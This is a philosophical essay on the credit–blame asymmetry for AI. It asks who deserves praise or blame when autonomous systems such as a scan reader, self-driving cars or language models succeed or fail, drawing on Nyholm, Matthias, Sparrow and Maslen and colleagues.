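# The credit–blame asymmetry in AI: who is credited when autonomous systems succeed and who is blamed when they fail

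## What does it mean to credit or blame someone for what a machine did?

To credit someone for an outcome is to hold them responsible for something good in a way that reflects well on them, which people express through praise. To blame someone is to hold them responsible for something bad in a way that reflects badly on them. People developed both practices for dealing with one another and extended them easily to tools, since a hammer does more or less what its user makes it do. Artificial intelligence (AI) systems fit these practices less well, because they can produce results that nobody chose in detail or could have predicted, and because several people and organisations are usually involved in each system. Philosophers have argued since the early 2000s about who deserves blame when such a system does harm, and began discussing credit for the good it does later. In *Generative AI entails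 a credit-blame asymmetry*, Porsdam Mann, Earp and colleagues (2023) argued that people who rely on AI can lose credit for good results while remaining open to blame for bad ones. The philosopher Sven Nyholm, a co-author, has also defended this thesis elsewhere.

### The scan-reading example

An invented case helps distinguish the designer, the deployer, the user and the system itself. A company builds a system that marks suspicious spots on chest scans, and trains it on thousands of old scans whose diagnosis doctors already know. A hospital buys the system and sets the rules for its use, including how much time each scan gets. A radiologist looks at the scan together with the system's marks and signs the report. The company is the designer, which builds and trains the system. The hospital is the deployer, which puts it to work in a particular setting, and the radiologist is the user, who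 acts on its output. Sometimes one person is both deployer and user, like a shopkeeper who installs a chatbot and answers customers with it.

Suppose the system marks a shadow on one scan that is too faint for any radiologist to see. The radiologist orders a biopsy, and surgeons remove a tumour early. On another patient's scan, the system misses a tumour. The radiologist signs the scan off as clear, and a year later the patient comes back with advanced cancer. Who gets the credit for finding the first tumour, and who gets the blame for missing the second?

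### Causing, answering, paying and deserving

Part of the difficulty is that "responsible" covers several different relations between a person and an outcome. The weakest is causing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* gives the example of someone who flips a switch and sets off an explosion she had no reason to expect. She caused the explosion, but it is doubtful that she is to blame. In the scan-reading example, the company, the hospital, the radiologist and the system all helped to cause both outcomes, so identifying causes does very little to settle who deserves credit or blame.

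Being answerable means owing someone an explanation. The patient with the missed tumour may want to know why her scan was reported as clear, and she can ask this without accusing anyone. *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) separates this duty from culpability and gives the example of a doctor who cannot explain a diagnosis to a patient because she relied on a system she does not understand. *Artificial Intelligence, Responsibility Attribution, and a Relational Justification of Explainability* (Coeckelbergh, 2019) bases the duty partly on the position of the person affected, who can demand reasons for a decision about her. On that view, the patient whose tumour was found also has a claim to an explanation, because she underwent a biopsy on the basis of a mark on a screen.

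Liability here means owing compensation, which often accompanies blame but doesn't require it. Under strict liability, a manufacturer pays for the harm its product does even if no one can show that it was careless. A hospital could therefore compensate the patient with the missed tumour while everyone agreed that nobody there had behaved badly. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci worry that legal reforms of this kind can leave unaddressed whether any human being remains morally responsible.

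The asymmetry thesis concerns a further matter, whether someone deserves credit or blame. The handbook chapter *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025) explains deserving credit or blame as being the rightful candidate for a certain response, such as praise or reward for something good, or disapproval or punishment for something bad. The response may never come. For example, a small lapse can be someone's fault without being worth a reprimand. Whether a person is the rightful candidate depends largely on the attitude behind the act. The philosopher P. F. Strawson observed in 1962 that people resent an injury done out of malice far more than the same injury done by accident. Gratitude is similar, since someone who benefits another person by accident has not done them a kindness.

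Job duties also matter. The radiologist's job includes checking scans, and neglecting a duty is one of the most common reasons people are blamed. She has this duty before anything goes right or wrong.

### Control and knowledge

Philosophers usually say a person must meet two conditions to deserve credit or blame, and both go back to Aristotle. The act must originate in the person, and she must not be ignorant of what she is doing. Modern writers call these the control condition and the knowledge (or "epistemic") condition.

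The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) illustrates the knowledge condition with John, who presses a button on a wall and starts a treadmill on which Mary is standing. She falls and breaks her arm. If John thought the button was a light switch, he does not seem blameworthy. But if he works at the fitness centre and threw away the operating booklet unread, or walked past a sign warning what the button does, his ignorance may be his own fault, and most philosophers hold that such ignorance is not a full excuse.

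They disagree about how much he would have to foresee. Some think John is to blame for the broken arm only if he believed an injury of that kind might follow. Others think it is enough that he believed someone might get hurt. The disagreement matters a good deal for machines that learn, even though it seems minor in John's case.

*The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004), which introduced that term for learning machines, starts from how people treat ordinary machines. A manufacturer specifies in the operating manual what the machine will do. An operator who follows the manual can predict the machine's behaviour, so control passes to her, and responsibility with it. If the machine doesn't behave as specified, responsibility returns to the manufacturer. In Matthias's example, someone who burns his house down with a candle that works normally is responsible for the fire, but the manufacturer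 is responsible if the candle explodes.

Machine learning gradually disrupts this arrangement. The programmer of conventional software writes each instruction and can later find the faulty one. A neural network stores what it has learned in many numerical weights, which training adjusts little by little until the network gives the right outputs for its training examples. Nobody can simply read the weights to see what the network has or hasn't learned, so its makers test it and infer what they can. Some systems also keep learning by trial and error after they are installed. Matthias describes lifts that adapt to the traffic in an office tower, and imagines one that leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor. The manufacturer may be able to prove that waiting times will approach an optimum in the long run, but it cannot rule out errors along the way, because such a system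 learns partly by making them.

The same goes for the scan reader. The company chose the training scans and the method, but no employee wrote a rule that made it find one tumour or miss the other. If that weakens the company's control over the failure, it also weakens its control over the success.

The company does have statistics from testing, which may show that the system misses, say, three tumours in a hundred. Matthias dismisses this sort of knowledge in a footnote because a statistical fact is no guarantee against errors, but that seems too quick. A company that knows its miss rate, and a hospital that has read it, can both foresee that some tumours will be missed, though not in which patients. That is enough if responsibility requires foreseeing only the general kind of harm, but not if it requires foreseeing the particular miss. Some philosophers deny that learning machines leave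 any gap in responsibility, partly because of the kind of foresight they think responsibility requires.

Designers also choose which errors to risk. Matthias describes a system that looks for lung cancer cells in biopsy images, intended for places without an experienced pathologist. Its builders made missed cancers very unlikely by accepting more false alarms. He concludes that the programmer did the best he could and cannot justly be held responsible for the false alarms, so long as people know the machine's limits beforehand. He may be right, but a designer controls and understands the balance between the two errors. A company that had tuned its scan reader the other way, to save hospitals the expense of false alarms, would have a much weaker excuse for the missed tumour.

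The radiologist has formal control, since she can overrule the system and the signature is hers, but she lacks knowledge. She acts on a mark she cannot confirm by eye when the system finds a tumour, and has no mark to check when it misses one. Long use of a machine can also make a person less attentive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) describes the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine that massively overdosed six patients in the 1980s. One operator testified that she had grown used to its many cryptic error messages, most of which had nothing to do with patient safety. She tended to ignore them and so overlooked an overdose. Whether such ignorance is an excuse depends, as it did with John, on what caused it. The radiologist's ignorance counts against her if she had stopped looking properly, but against the hospital if it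 allowed her forty seconds a scan.

### The responsibility gap

Matthias concluded that nobody has enough control over a growing class of machine actions to be justly held responsible for them, and he called this the responsibility gap. Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, raised the problem for weapons. He imagined an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have clearly shown that they want to surrender, and asked who could be tried for the crime. The programmers may have warned the buyers that the weapon could attack the wrong targets, and the more it learns from experience, the less they can predict or control its choices. The commanding officer took a risk by sending it out, as he would by firing long-range artillery, but artillery does not select its own targets, and the more a weapon does so, the less fair it is to hold him responsible. Sparrow argued that the machine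 itself cannot be punished, because punishment requires a capacity to suffer, which no foreseeable weapon has. He compared such weapons to child soldiers, who act too independently for their commanders to control them yet are not fully responsible for what they do. He held that using these weapons would be unethical, because a just war requires that someone can be held responsible for the deaths in it.

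An AI scan reader differs greatly from Sparrow's aircraft, and a person makes the final decision. Sparrow also considered a closer case, in which a fighter pilot's AI display shows which aircraft are friends and which are enemies. He asked whether the pilot is responsible if the display is wrong and the pilot fires, but left the question open. The radiologist with her marked-up scan is in much the same position.

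Blaming the software itself is a weak position in this debate. Coeckelbergh assumes that AI systems lack the freedom and consciousness that responsibility requires. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* adds that praising or punishing something is pointless if the praise or punishment cannot affect it, though the chapter allows that this might change one day. For now, a system that finds one tumour and misses another is a cause of both outcomes but deserves neither credit nor blame.

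What philosophers call the problem of many hands is also easy to mistake for a responsibility gap. In such cases plenty of people may be at fault, but it is hard to work out who did what. The Therac-25 overdoses, for example, resulted from software errors, inadequate testing, a bad interface and exaggerated claims of reliability, among other things, and the investigators Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner found it hard to place the blame on any single person. In a true responsibility gap, even someone with a complete record of events would find nobody who deserved the blame.

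The survey article *Responsibility Gaps* describes this as a mismatch in which theories of responsibility allow less responsibility to be assigned than people's firm intuitions demand. It also reports a test by the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich, under which there is a gap when something with at least minimal agency does something for which no one is responsible, but for which a human being who had done the same would have been. In the case of the missed tumour, a colleague who overlooked it by reading the scan carelessly would have been to blame. Since the system overlooked it instead, there is a gap if the company, the hospital and the radiologist all have good excuses.

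The same test applies to the tumour that the system found. A colleague who had spotted that shadow through skill and patience would have deserved credit. If nobody deserves credit when the system spots it, something is missing there too. Porsdam Mann and colleagues call it a negative responsibility gap when it is unclear who, if anyone, deserves blame, and a positive one when the same is true of credit. They define the terms for text that language models write, but the terms apply just as well to scans. It is not surprising that the negative gap came first, because blame can bring sanctions and the conditions for it have therefore seemed more urgent. English has a similar slant, since speakers say that someone "is to blame" for a thing but have no matching idiom for praise.

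Each party in the scan-reading example can claim credit for the found tumour and defend itself over the missed one. The company's system picked out what no human would have seen, the hospital brought the system in, and the radiologist took a faint mark seriously when she could have dismissed it. When a tumour is missed, the company will cite its published miss rate, the hospital will cite the radiologist's signature, and the radiologist will say that the screen showed no mark and that she had little time.

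Experiments can help show which of these pleas people accept, but not which they ought to accept. Earp, Porsdam Mann, Liu and colleagues (2024) asked laypeople in several countries, including the United Kingdom, China and Singapore, to judge users who had produced beneficial or harmful text with a language model. Participants generally gave more credit to users of a model personalised to them than to users of a standard one, but the type of model made no significant difference to blame, with a partial exception among the Chinese participants. How people judge and how they ought to judge are hard to separate fully, because the mismatch view defines a gap partly by what people's intuitions demand, but those intuitions can be wrong. Someone who has lost her home in a storm may badly want a culprit, but all sides accept that nobody is to blame if everyone took reasonable precautions. The feeling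 that the radiologist must be at fault, or that the company must deserve the applause, could be a similar mistake.

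## What exactly does Nyholm claim?

In his first contribution to this debate, *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems*, Nyholm (2017) discussed only harm and was sceptical of responsibility gaps. The paper, which reached print in 2018, begins with two crashes. In February 2016 one of Google's self-driving cars hit a bus in California, and Google said that it bore "some responsibility". In May a Tesla in "autopilot" mode hit a truck that its sensors had not spotted, and the man in the Tesla died. Tesla expressed sympathy for his family but stressed that the customer is "always in control and responsible". Nyholm addressed credit later, first in work with co-authors and then in a series of lectures.

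### People as supervisors of machines

Sparrow had argued that when a weapon chooses its own targets, nobody can fairly be held responsible for the choice. Nyholm accepted that such machines are agents of a kind, but denied that they act independently. He distinguished several grades of agency. The most basic agent pursues a goal in response to its surroundings, like a robot that finds objects of a certain shape and puts them in a bucket. A more advanced agent also follows rules, and may do so under the supervision of an authority that can stop it or take over. A responsible agent must also be able to understand criticism and respond by defending its conduct or changing it. A self-driving car follows traffic rules under supervision, but it is not a responsible agent because it cannot discuss whether it acted well.

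He then asked who starts the activity. A child playing with its toys while its parents watch is acting on its own. If a parent tells the child to rake leaves and oversees the raking, the two are acting together, even if the child does most of the work. A self-driving car resembles the child with the rake, because the passenger chooses the destination, designers and lawmakers set the safety rules, and somebody can intervene. Nyholm illustrated where responsibility lies in such partnerships by imagining an adult and a child robbing a bank on the adult's initiative, with the child holding the gun. The adult is responsible, although the child does most of the robbing.

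On this view, unpredictability is no excuse. Someone who knowingly uses dangerous equipment that runs on a randomising algorithm is responsible for the harm it causes, even though she can't predict what it will do. A responsibility gap would require a machine outside human supervision. Nyholm's example is a military robot that appears on a battlefield out of nowhere. He also allows that gaps could open if people lost control of advanced robots.

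Deciding which humans are responsible is harder. If the person in the car supervises the driving and can take over, Nyholm thought Tesla's answer made sense. If the company monitors the car and keeps updating it, its engineers seem to carry most of the responsibility. Often both descriptions are true, with a private owner deciding where the car goes and the company determining how it gets there. Nyholm did not try to settle which of them is more responsible. He suggested questions such as who can stop the machine, whose preferences it follows, who is best placed to watch it, and who understands roughly how it works.

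In the scan-reading example, these questions have different answers. The radiologist can overrule the system, the company understands it best, and the hospital decides how fast she must work with it. So Nyholm's account gives good reason to think that someone is answerable for the missed tumour, but it doesn't identify who.

The paper does not discuss credit, but its account of supervision helps to explain why a supervisor might be blamed for a machine's failures without getting much credit for its successes. If the child rakes the lawn beautifully, most of the praise goes to the child. When a machine carries out most of a task, there is no child to praise, and the supervisor may not deserve much praise for having asked and watched, but she is still the person who should have stepped in if something went wrong.

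### The 2023 argument

Nyholm and the philosopher John Danaher wrote a joint paper on credit, *Automation, Work and the Achievement Gap*. In a 2020 blog post of the same name announcing the paper, Danaher wrote that autonomous technologies might create a positive responsibility gap by undermining human achievements. Nyholm also spoke on praise, blame and AI at the University of Münster's *Artificial Decision-Making* (2022) conference, some months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, which became an example that almost any reader would know.

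Porsdam Mann and colleagues, who included both Nyholm and Danaher, published their comment in the journal *Nature Machine Intelligence* in May 2023. Its central argument has five steps, of which the fourth is implicit:

1. A person can deserve blame for a bad outcome that she never intended, if she was reckless or negligent in bringing it about.
2. A person deserves credit for a good outcome only if she put in some effort, showed some talent or made some sacrifice to bring it about.
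3. A person can produce good text with a language model while doing little or none of this.
4. Relying on a language model does not stop a person from being reckless or negligent in how she uses the text.
5. So people who rely on language models may deserve less credit for good text, while remaining open to blame for the harm that bad text does.

The condition for blame comes from traditional theories that many legal standards reflect. Porsdam Mann and colleagues based the condition for credit on the debate about human enhancement, where philosophers ask how much credit someone, such as an athlete, deserves for a performance assisted by technology.

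Their example of missing credit is an exam paper written by ChatGPT. However good the answers are, the student who hands it in has shown little skill or effort, so she deserves no credit for them. She may also deserve blame for cheating, but that blame is for deceiving her examiners and doesn't depend on the quality of the answers. Their example of blame is someone who harms other people by using generated text that contains careless errors. Putting little work into the text doesn't excuse this person, and may be exactly what they did wrong.

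The conclusion is weaker than "no credit, full blame." If a writer carefully checks every claim but misses an error that nobody could have been expected to catch, she is neither reckless nor negligent, so the argument gives no reason to blame her. Credit also comes in degrees. Porsdam Mann and colleagues say that little effort earns limited credit, which leaves open that someone who heavily rewrites a draft could earn a good deal. The wording is cautious too: society "might be justified" in holding careless users to account, and people "may deserve" less credit.

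One sentence in the published version is harder to reconcile with the premises. As Danaher quoted it on his blog, Porsdam Mann and colleagues wrote that generative AI "elevates the bar for earning credit", while the standards for blame remain the same. But premise 2 sets the same bar with or without a language model, and the technology changes how much the user does to clear it. If the bar has risen, someone who spends an evening prompting, checking and rewriting earns less credit than someone who spends an equally demanding evening writing by hand. If the bar has stayed where it was, they earn the same credit, and only users who make little effort earn less. The five steps support the second reading as they stand.

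Premises 1 and 2 are not about AI, so if they are true, credit was already harder to deserve than blame before computers existed. Premise 3 adds that AI makes credit even harder to deserve by removing occasions for effort and talent. Someone could therefore accept that credit is generally harder to deserve but doubt that AI makes much difference, for instance because they think skilled use of AI takes as much talent as the work it replaces.

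### From language models to AI in general

Nyholm had already applied the argument more widely in April 2023, at the University of Toronto, in *AI, responsibility gaps, and asymmetries between praise and blame*. He started from the idea that AI's purpose is to take over tasks that people need their intelligence to perform. If a task no longer requires a person's intelligence, effort or particular talents, she has less justification for claiming credit when it goes well. People may still deserve blame if they hand the task over and allow the technology to cause harm sometimes. His examples included self-driving car crashes, military uses and medical diagnosis as well as generated text, and he was concerned about workplaces where people want recognition for what they do.

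Premise 3 is less secure in some of these settings. The student with the exam paper hands over nearly the whole task, whereas the radiologist still examines the scan, decides what to do about a mark and signs the report. How much credit she loses depends on how much of the skilled work the system now does for her.

The lectures also differ in how strongly they put the claim. In Toronto, Nyholm said that it "might be harder" to deserve praise than blame. In *Generative AI's Gappiness*, a keynote that December, Nyholm (2023) held that it is in general "much harder" with generative AI. HIDA's lecture announcement, *AI, Responsibility Gaps, and Asymmetries between Credit and Blame* (2025), has "typically harder" and also covers AI-supported diagnosis. A few well-chosen examples can show that praise might be harder to deserve, but a claim about what is typical also needs evidence of how much skill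 and effort people usually put in when they work with AI.

### Three differences between credit and blame

Nyholm (2024) gave the fullest version of the account in a Hong Kong lecture, *AI, Positive and Negative Responsibility Gaps, and Two Asymmetries*. The lecture covers the incentives people have to claim credit or accept blame and the conditions for deserving each, then draws a conclusion about how easily each kind of responsibility gap can be filled.

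The asymmetry in incentives arises because credit can bring promotion and a good reputation, while blame can bring penalties and lawsuits. People therefore have reason to claim credit and avoid blame, whatever they deserve. Google was an exception when it accepted some responsibility for its crash. Another was the artist Boris Eldagsen, who declined a Sony World Photography prize in 2023 because he had made the winning image with generative AI, according to a Big Think article about Nyholm and his book *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Eldagsen argued that nobody earns credit as a photographer by relying on such a system, which is close to Nyholm's view of what credit requires.

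Most people are less scrupulous. They seek credit they may not deserve and avoid blame they may deserve, and AI makes the temptation worse. When a system does much of the work, a person has a weaker claim to credit but wants it just as much. She also wants to escape blame as much as ever, and she can now point to the machine, even if she was just as careless as she would have been without it.

This can mislead anyone trying to find a gap. A positive gap is easy to overlook when several people claim credit for a success and none of them deserves it. When everyone denies fault for a failure, there can seem to be a negative gap even though somebody is to blame. In *The Future of Human Responsibility*, a chapter in a companion to the applied philosophy of AI, Nyholm (2025) argues that philosophers studying responsibility gaps need to consider both people's motives and the criteria for praise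 and blame.

In *AI and the Risk of Undermining Human Responsibility*, an online lecture for an audience in Graz, Nyholm argued that positive gaps are harder to fill than negative ones. His reason was that to deserve praise a person must, among other things, show talent, effort and sensitivity to reasons, which means noticing the considerations that matter and acting on them. An organisation can give someone a duty to supervise a machine, and she will deserve blame if she neglects it, but it can't make her deserve praise for talent or effort she didn't show.

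Nyholm's claim that positive gaps are harder to fill than negative ones makes sense only if filling a gap means finding someone who deserves the credit or blame. If a volunteer were enough, positive gaps would be easier to fill, since plenty of people will volunteer for credit. The claim therefore depends on his view of what people must do to deserve credit or blame, and anyone who rejects that view has little reason to accept the claim.

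In the 2023 comment, a "gap" is a lack of clarity, but in the Hong Kong lecture it exists when people cannot justifiably take credit or receive blame. A good record of who did what might close the first kind of gap, but it would not close the second if it showed that nobody had done anything creditable.

### The two scans again

Given the asymmetry in incentives, the rival claims of the company, the hospital and the radiologist are to be expected. The radiologist's skill played no part in finding the faint shadow, but she may deserve credit for what she did next. If the hospital requires a biopsy for every mark, she followed a rule. If the decision was hers, and she weighed a faint mark against the patient's history and the risks of a biopsy, she showed the sensitivity to reasons that Nyholm has in mind and would deserve credit for a good decision.

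If the missed tumour was visible and the radiologist barely glanced at the scan because the screen showed no mark, she was as negligent as a colleague who barely glanced at a scan without an AI system, and Nyholm's argument does not reduce her blame. If a careful radiologist would also have missed the tumour, this one does not deserve blame.

The hospital could decide in advance that its head of radiology will answer for every report. The patient whose tumour was missed would then have someone who owes her an explanation, though he would not be culpable unless he had neglected something himself. Naming him as the person to thank for the tumour that was found would do much less, because he had no part in finding it.

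### Users, designers and deployers

The published argument is about people who use AI. Porsdam Mann and colleagues write about individuals who rely on language models, and about harm that arises when "they or their organizations" use them. They discuss developers mainly in their recommendations, which are that developers should stress that outputs may be inaccurate, attach disclaimers and improve content moderation. The Toronto lecture extends the argument to anyone who hands tasks over to AI, including deployers such as the hospital. Cao (2026) also focuses on users in *What Makes Creation Human?*, drawing on Nyholm's work to ask when a creator who uses generative AI can count as the author of the result.

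Nyholm's thesis about users concerns the credit and blame people deserve. A separate worry is that people overlook an autonomous system's designers when it succeeds and blame whoever deployed it when it fails. That worry is about whom people notice and hold responsible, so either claim could be true without the other.

The 2023 premises also don't support extending the argument from users to designers. Building a system that finds tumours takes much effort and talent, so its designers easily meet the condition for credit, at least for the system if not for each tumour it finds. Overlooking the designers of a good scan reader may therefore withhold credit they have earned, whereas declining to praise the student for her ChatGPT exam paper withholds nothing she is owed. On the user thesis, careless users remain blameworthy, which is compatible with careless designers being blameworthy too.

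Support for the idea that success hides designers comes mostly from commentary. Cybernetic Forests' *The System From Nowhere*, an essay on the AI industry, argues that people should ask how engineers do something, not how "the model" does it. Nyholm's own remarks partly count against the idea. He told Big Think that people admire AI as an engineering achievement, which suggests they have not entirely forgotten the engineers, though he left open whether anyone could claim the victory of AlphaGo, the Go-playing program. An AIhub essay argues that success also hides the workers who keep a system reliable by constantly correcting its failures, while the system gets the credit. These workers are on the deployer's side.

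Tesla's statement supports the other half of the thesis, that deployers are blamed for failures, provided that the driver counts as the deployer. Google's response is weak evidence against that claim, because Google was testing its own car and so was both designer and deployer. The philosopher Jan Wasserziehr, in *Don't blame AI for its mistakes*, argues that treating AI systems as human makes it easier for their creators to dodge responsibility. That would explain how designers escape blame, but the blame he describes goes to the machine rather than the deployer.

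Some experimental evidence fits his description better than it fits the designer–deployer thesis. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), a study of mock jurors, reviews an earlier experiment in which people read short accounts of moral violations based on publicised AI failures. They attributed more wrongness to the AI, but not to the organisation, the programmers or the users behind it.

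## Is credit really harder to deserve than blame?

Nyholm's thesis depends on three premises, not on what the people in such experiments think. The premises are that carelessness is enough for blame, that credit takes effort, talent or sacrifice, and that AI removes chances to use effort and talent but not chances to be careless.

### Negligence, recklessness and opaque systems

Porsdam Mann and colleagues did not define recklessness or negligence. Lawyers usually call a person reckless if she knows she is running a serious risk and runs it without a good enough reason, and negligent if she fails to notice a risk that a reasonably careful person in her position would have noticed. Suppose someone prints a chatbot's advice on drug doses in a leaflet for patients without checking it. She is reckless if she knows that chatbots sometimes get doses wrong, and negligent if the thought never occurred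 to her but should have.

Brink and Nelkin (2013) argue in *Fairness and the Architecture of Responsibility* that criminal and moral responsibility have very similar structures, which gives some support for using these legal terms in ethics. Negligence is harder to justify than recklessness as a ground for blame, because the negligent person never chose to run the risk. Some philosophers conclude that she deserves no moral blame, while others trace her ignorance to an earlier fault, such as throwing away an operating booklet unread. Nyholm doesn't have to settle this, since recklessness alone would support his premise. Warnings also make negligence less common and recklessness more common. If a chatbot's maker prints under every answer that it may contain mistakes, a user who publishes an answer without checking it can hardly claim that she was unaware of the risk.

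Users of an opaque system usually know that some of its outputs will be wrong, and that is often as much foresight as blame requires. But carelessness also requires neglecting a reasonable precaution. Suppose the scan reader misses only tumours so faint that no radiologist could see them, and finds more of the rest than any radiologist would. The radiologist can foresee that some patients will be harmed, but she is not negligent, because looking harder would not help them and switching the system off would harm more people. She would also have an excuse if a scanner update made the images slightly brighter and the system began to miss tumours it used to find, at least until someone had reason to suspect a problem.

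This is a problem for the asymmetry thesis. As systems become more accurate and harder to check, users have fewer ways to be careless, so they may come to deserve less blame as well as less credit. Nyholm could reply that relying on the system at all may be careless. In 2023 Porsdam Mann and colleagues recommended that people vet a language model's output before using it and not yet use it in important decisions. A user who ignored that advice might have been at fault however hard the output was to check.

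The reply works while a system is unproven, but it weakens as evidence for the system builds up. Eventually it may be careless not to use the system. Maslen, Savulescu and Hunt (2019), in *Praiseworthiness and Motivational Enhancement*, imagine a researcher seeking a treatment for a deadly virus who insists on doing every calculation by hand, although a new tool would save him most of the work. They call this reckless because he risks hundreds of lives by making failure more likely.

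### Costly commitment

Porsdam Mann and colleagues cite the same paper to support their claim that credit takes effort, talent or sacrifice. In that paper, which is about drugs that increase motivation, Maslen and colleagues argue against the view that people deserve praise only for what they find hard. They describe two men who dislike training and who both run a marathon in 2 hours 58 minutes. Jacek forces himself to train, while Maurice takes a drug that makes training less of a burden. All else being equal, Maurice would deserve less praise. But he may also train for longer, or risk injury and side effects, and taking the drug may itself show how much the race matters to him.

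What earns praise, in their view, is costly commitment to a valuable end. A committed person voluntarily keeps putting the end first and spends limited resources on it, such as time, energy, money or her own wellbeing. Effort is only one of these costs. She must have chosen the activity, so an offender who does community service against his will is not a candidate for praise. For people who pass that test, their proposal comes to roughly this:

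praise deserved = (cost + strength of commitment) × value of the end

Because the value of the end multiplies the other factors, someone who devotes herself to counting blades of grass deserves almost no praise, and someone devoted to an evil end deserves more blame the more devoted she is. The relevant cost is what a person can expect when she commits herself, so a risk counts even if nothing goes wrong. A commitment can also be strong when its cost is low. A student who removes distractions before she studies makes her work easier, but she shows commitment by doing so. On this account, the value of the end is also adjusted for what the particular person can achieve, so people with modest gifts can still deserve the highest praise.

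Under the 2023 premise, people can also deserve credit for their talent, whereas Maslen and colleagues treat natural talent largely as luck and give people credit for what they do with it.

### A prodigy, a lucky rescue and a careful radiologist

People who excel with little apparent effort seem to be a counterexample to any view that bases praise on effort. Maslen and colleagues answer that Roger Federer's easy-looking shots and Usain Bolt's smiling finishes took years of training, and they call this "effortful effortlessness". Their answer doesn't cover the rare prodigy who barely practised. Danaher and Nyholm, in their joint paper on achievement, suppose that Mozart could compose an opera with less effort than a lesser composer, and say this may not make it any less of an achievement. Bowman-Smart and Savulescu (2020), in *The Ethics of Motivational Neuro-Doping in Sport*, suggest a way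 to keep both intuitions by distinguishing between deserving praise, deserving the prize, and being admired for a performance. The prodigy might win the prize and be widely admired while deserving only modest praise.

Nyholm can keep talent as a ground of credit, but then a user with a natural talent for picking the best of a model's drafts could also earn credit with little effort. Such users would lose less credit by using AI than his argument suggests.

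Luck is a better test of Nyholm's view. If a bored man kicks a ball off a pier, and a drowning swimmer he hasn't seen grabs it and survives, the man deserves no credit for saving a life. But if he kicks a loose brick off the pier without looking and hits the swimmer, he is to blame. This supports Nyholm, because carelessness is enough for blame, while credit requires effort.

A person can deserve credit even when the outcome involves luck. A woman who dives in to save the swimmer and reaches him only because the current happens to turn deserves a great deal of credit, because she accepted a serious risk. The student whose ChatGPT exam answers turn out to be excellent is more like the man with the ball.

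Suppose 1,000 scans contain tumours and a radiologist's system marks 970 of them. She examines every scan carefully and finds 20 of the 30 that the system missed, while the tumours in the other ten are too faint for anyone to see. She deserves credit for the 20 and no blame for the ten. A careless colleague who signs whatever the screen shows would deserve no credit for the 970 and would be to blame for missing the 20. Nyholm's pattern, in which people lose credit but not blame, therefore fits the careless radiologist much better than the careful one.

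The careful one may still lose some credit, because the system now points out many of the 970 that she would have found herself before the hospital bought it. If she examines each scan before the marks appear, she may lose none. How much credit people lose therefore depends a good deal on how they use AI.

### Prompting, selecting and checking

This raises a doubt about the premise that AI removes what earns credit. A writer who uses a language model may try a dozen prompts, reject most of the results, check the facts and rewrite what is left. Choosing well takes judgement, and checking a technical claim can take more knowledge than writing a plausible one. Porsdam Mann and colleagues, for example, disclosed that ChatGPT had produced a brainstorming document for their comment, and that they had then drafted their own manuscript using some of its themes. They surely deserve much more credit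 for the comment than the student does for her exam paper.

Danaher and Nyholm considered a version of this objection. An Uber driver no longer has to look for customers or plan routes, but he may drive longer hours and work harder for good ratings. They replied that such extra time and effort can be arbitrary or counterproductive, and that people may spend it on less valuable tasks. The reply is convincing for a driver who works longer only because the pay is low. It is less convincing for the radiologist, because her checking contributes directly to the diagnosis, which is as valuable as it ever was.

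Maslen and colleagues also accept that people can earn credit by choosing to make their work easier, if they do so for the sake of the goal it serves. Athletes whose coach secretly puts a motivational drug in their breakfast show no extra commitment, but an athlete who decides to take it might. Likewise, a radiologist who campaigned for the scan reader so that patients would get their results sooner has shown commitment to that goal. A colleague who arrived to find it already installed has not shown that commitment.

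Credit also depends on what people do with the effort they save. Maslen and colleagues compare developing one vaccine with developing three with the same total effort. The person who develops three deserves more praise overall, although each vaccine took less effort. Similarly, a radiologist who spends the time she saves on other patients might deserve less credit for each report but more for her year's work.

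Nyholm could accept this, because his thesis is about credit for particular outcomes. But it makes the loss of credit less worrying for people who can decide how to use the time they save. A worker whose employer gives her more outputs to approve is in a worse position.

### Duty as a rival explanation

The asymmetry may have a simpler explanation that has nothing to do with AI. People deserve blame when they harm others through carelessness, but they earn little praise for being careful, because that is their duty. Praise goes mainly to people who do more than they have to, so a driver is rarely congratulated for getting home without hitting a cyclist.

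Moya, in *Alternatives and Responsibility*, defends the part about blame. He argues that people judging someone's conduct first ask whether she should have acted as she did. She is to blame only if she shouldn't have, whereas praise doesn't presuppose that anyone broke a duty.

Some of Moya's examples suggest that people can earn more than a little praise for doing their duty, and he does not claim otherwise. He thinks Martin Luther deserves praise for refusing to recant, although Luther was doing what he should, and that a decent father can deserve praise for caring for his daughters. So the claim that people earn little praise for doing their duty is most plausible for easy duties. It is difficult to work out from Maslen and colleagues' account how much praise a person earns for fulfilling a hard duty, because they say they are discussing acts that go beyond duty.

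Duty can't be the whole explanation, because people also deserve different amounts of credit for work that nobody is obliged to do. Suppose one person spends a weekend writing a poem for a friend's birthday, while another gets an equally good one from a chatbot in ten seconds. Neither had a duty to write a poem, yet the second person deserves less credit. Nyholm's premises, unlike duty, explain this difference. He can therefore grant that duty explains part of the asymmetry and claim only that AI makes it larger.

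Gogoshin (2024), in *A way forward for responsibility in the age of AI*, argues that AI introduces no new difficulty for praise and blame, because the whole practice of holding people responsible was already badly flawed. That is a reason to care less about who deserves credit, but it does not show that someone who used a chatbot deserves as much credit as someone who spent the weekend writing.

Conceding this much to the duty explanation still narrows Nyholm's thesis. Radiologists probably earned little credit for routine scans, so they have little to lose to AI. Poets have more credit to lose, but their poems seldom hurt anyone. His thesis is therefore most plausible for work that shows skill and can do serious harm, such as a difficult diagnosis or a newspaper investigation.

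### Diligence

If people deserve blame for harm that follows from careless checking, it seems they should also deserve credit for good results that follow from careful checking. Users of AI have a lot to check, so checking it carefully might restore some of the credit they lose.

The duty explanation suggests an objection, which is that credit and blame are symmetrical around a standard of care. On this view, people deserve blame for falling below the standard and credit for exceeding it, but most people at work probably stay close to it. A radiologist who takes the care her job requires has avoided negligence, but she may not have done anything that calls for praise. She would earn more credit if she noticed a pattern in the system's misses and stayed late to go back through old scans.

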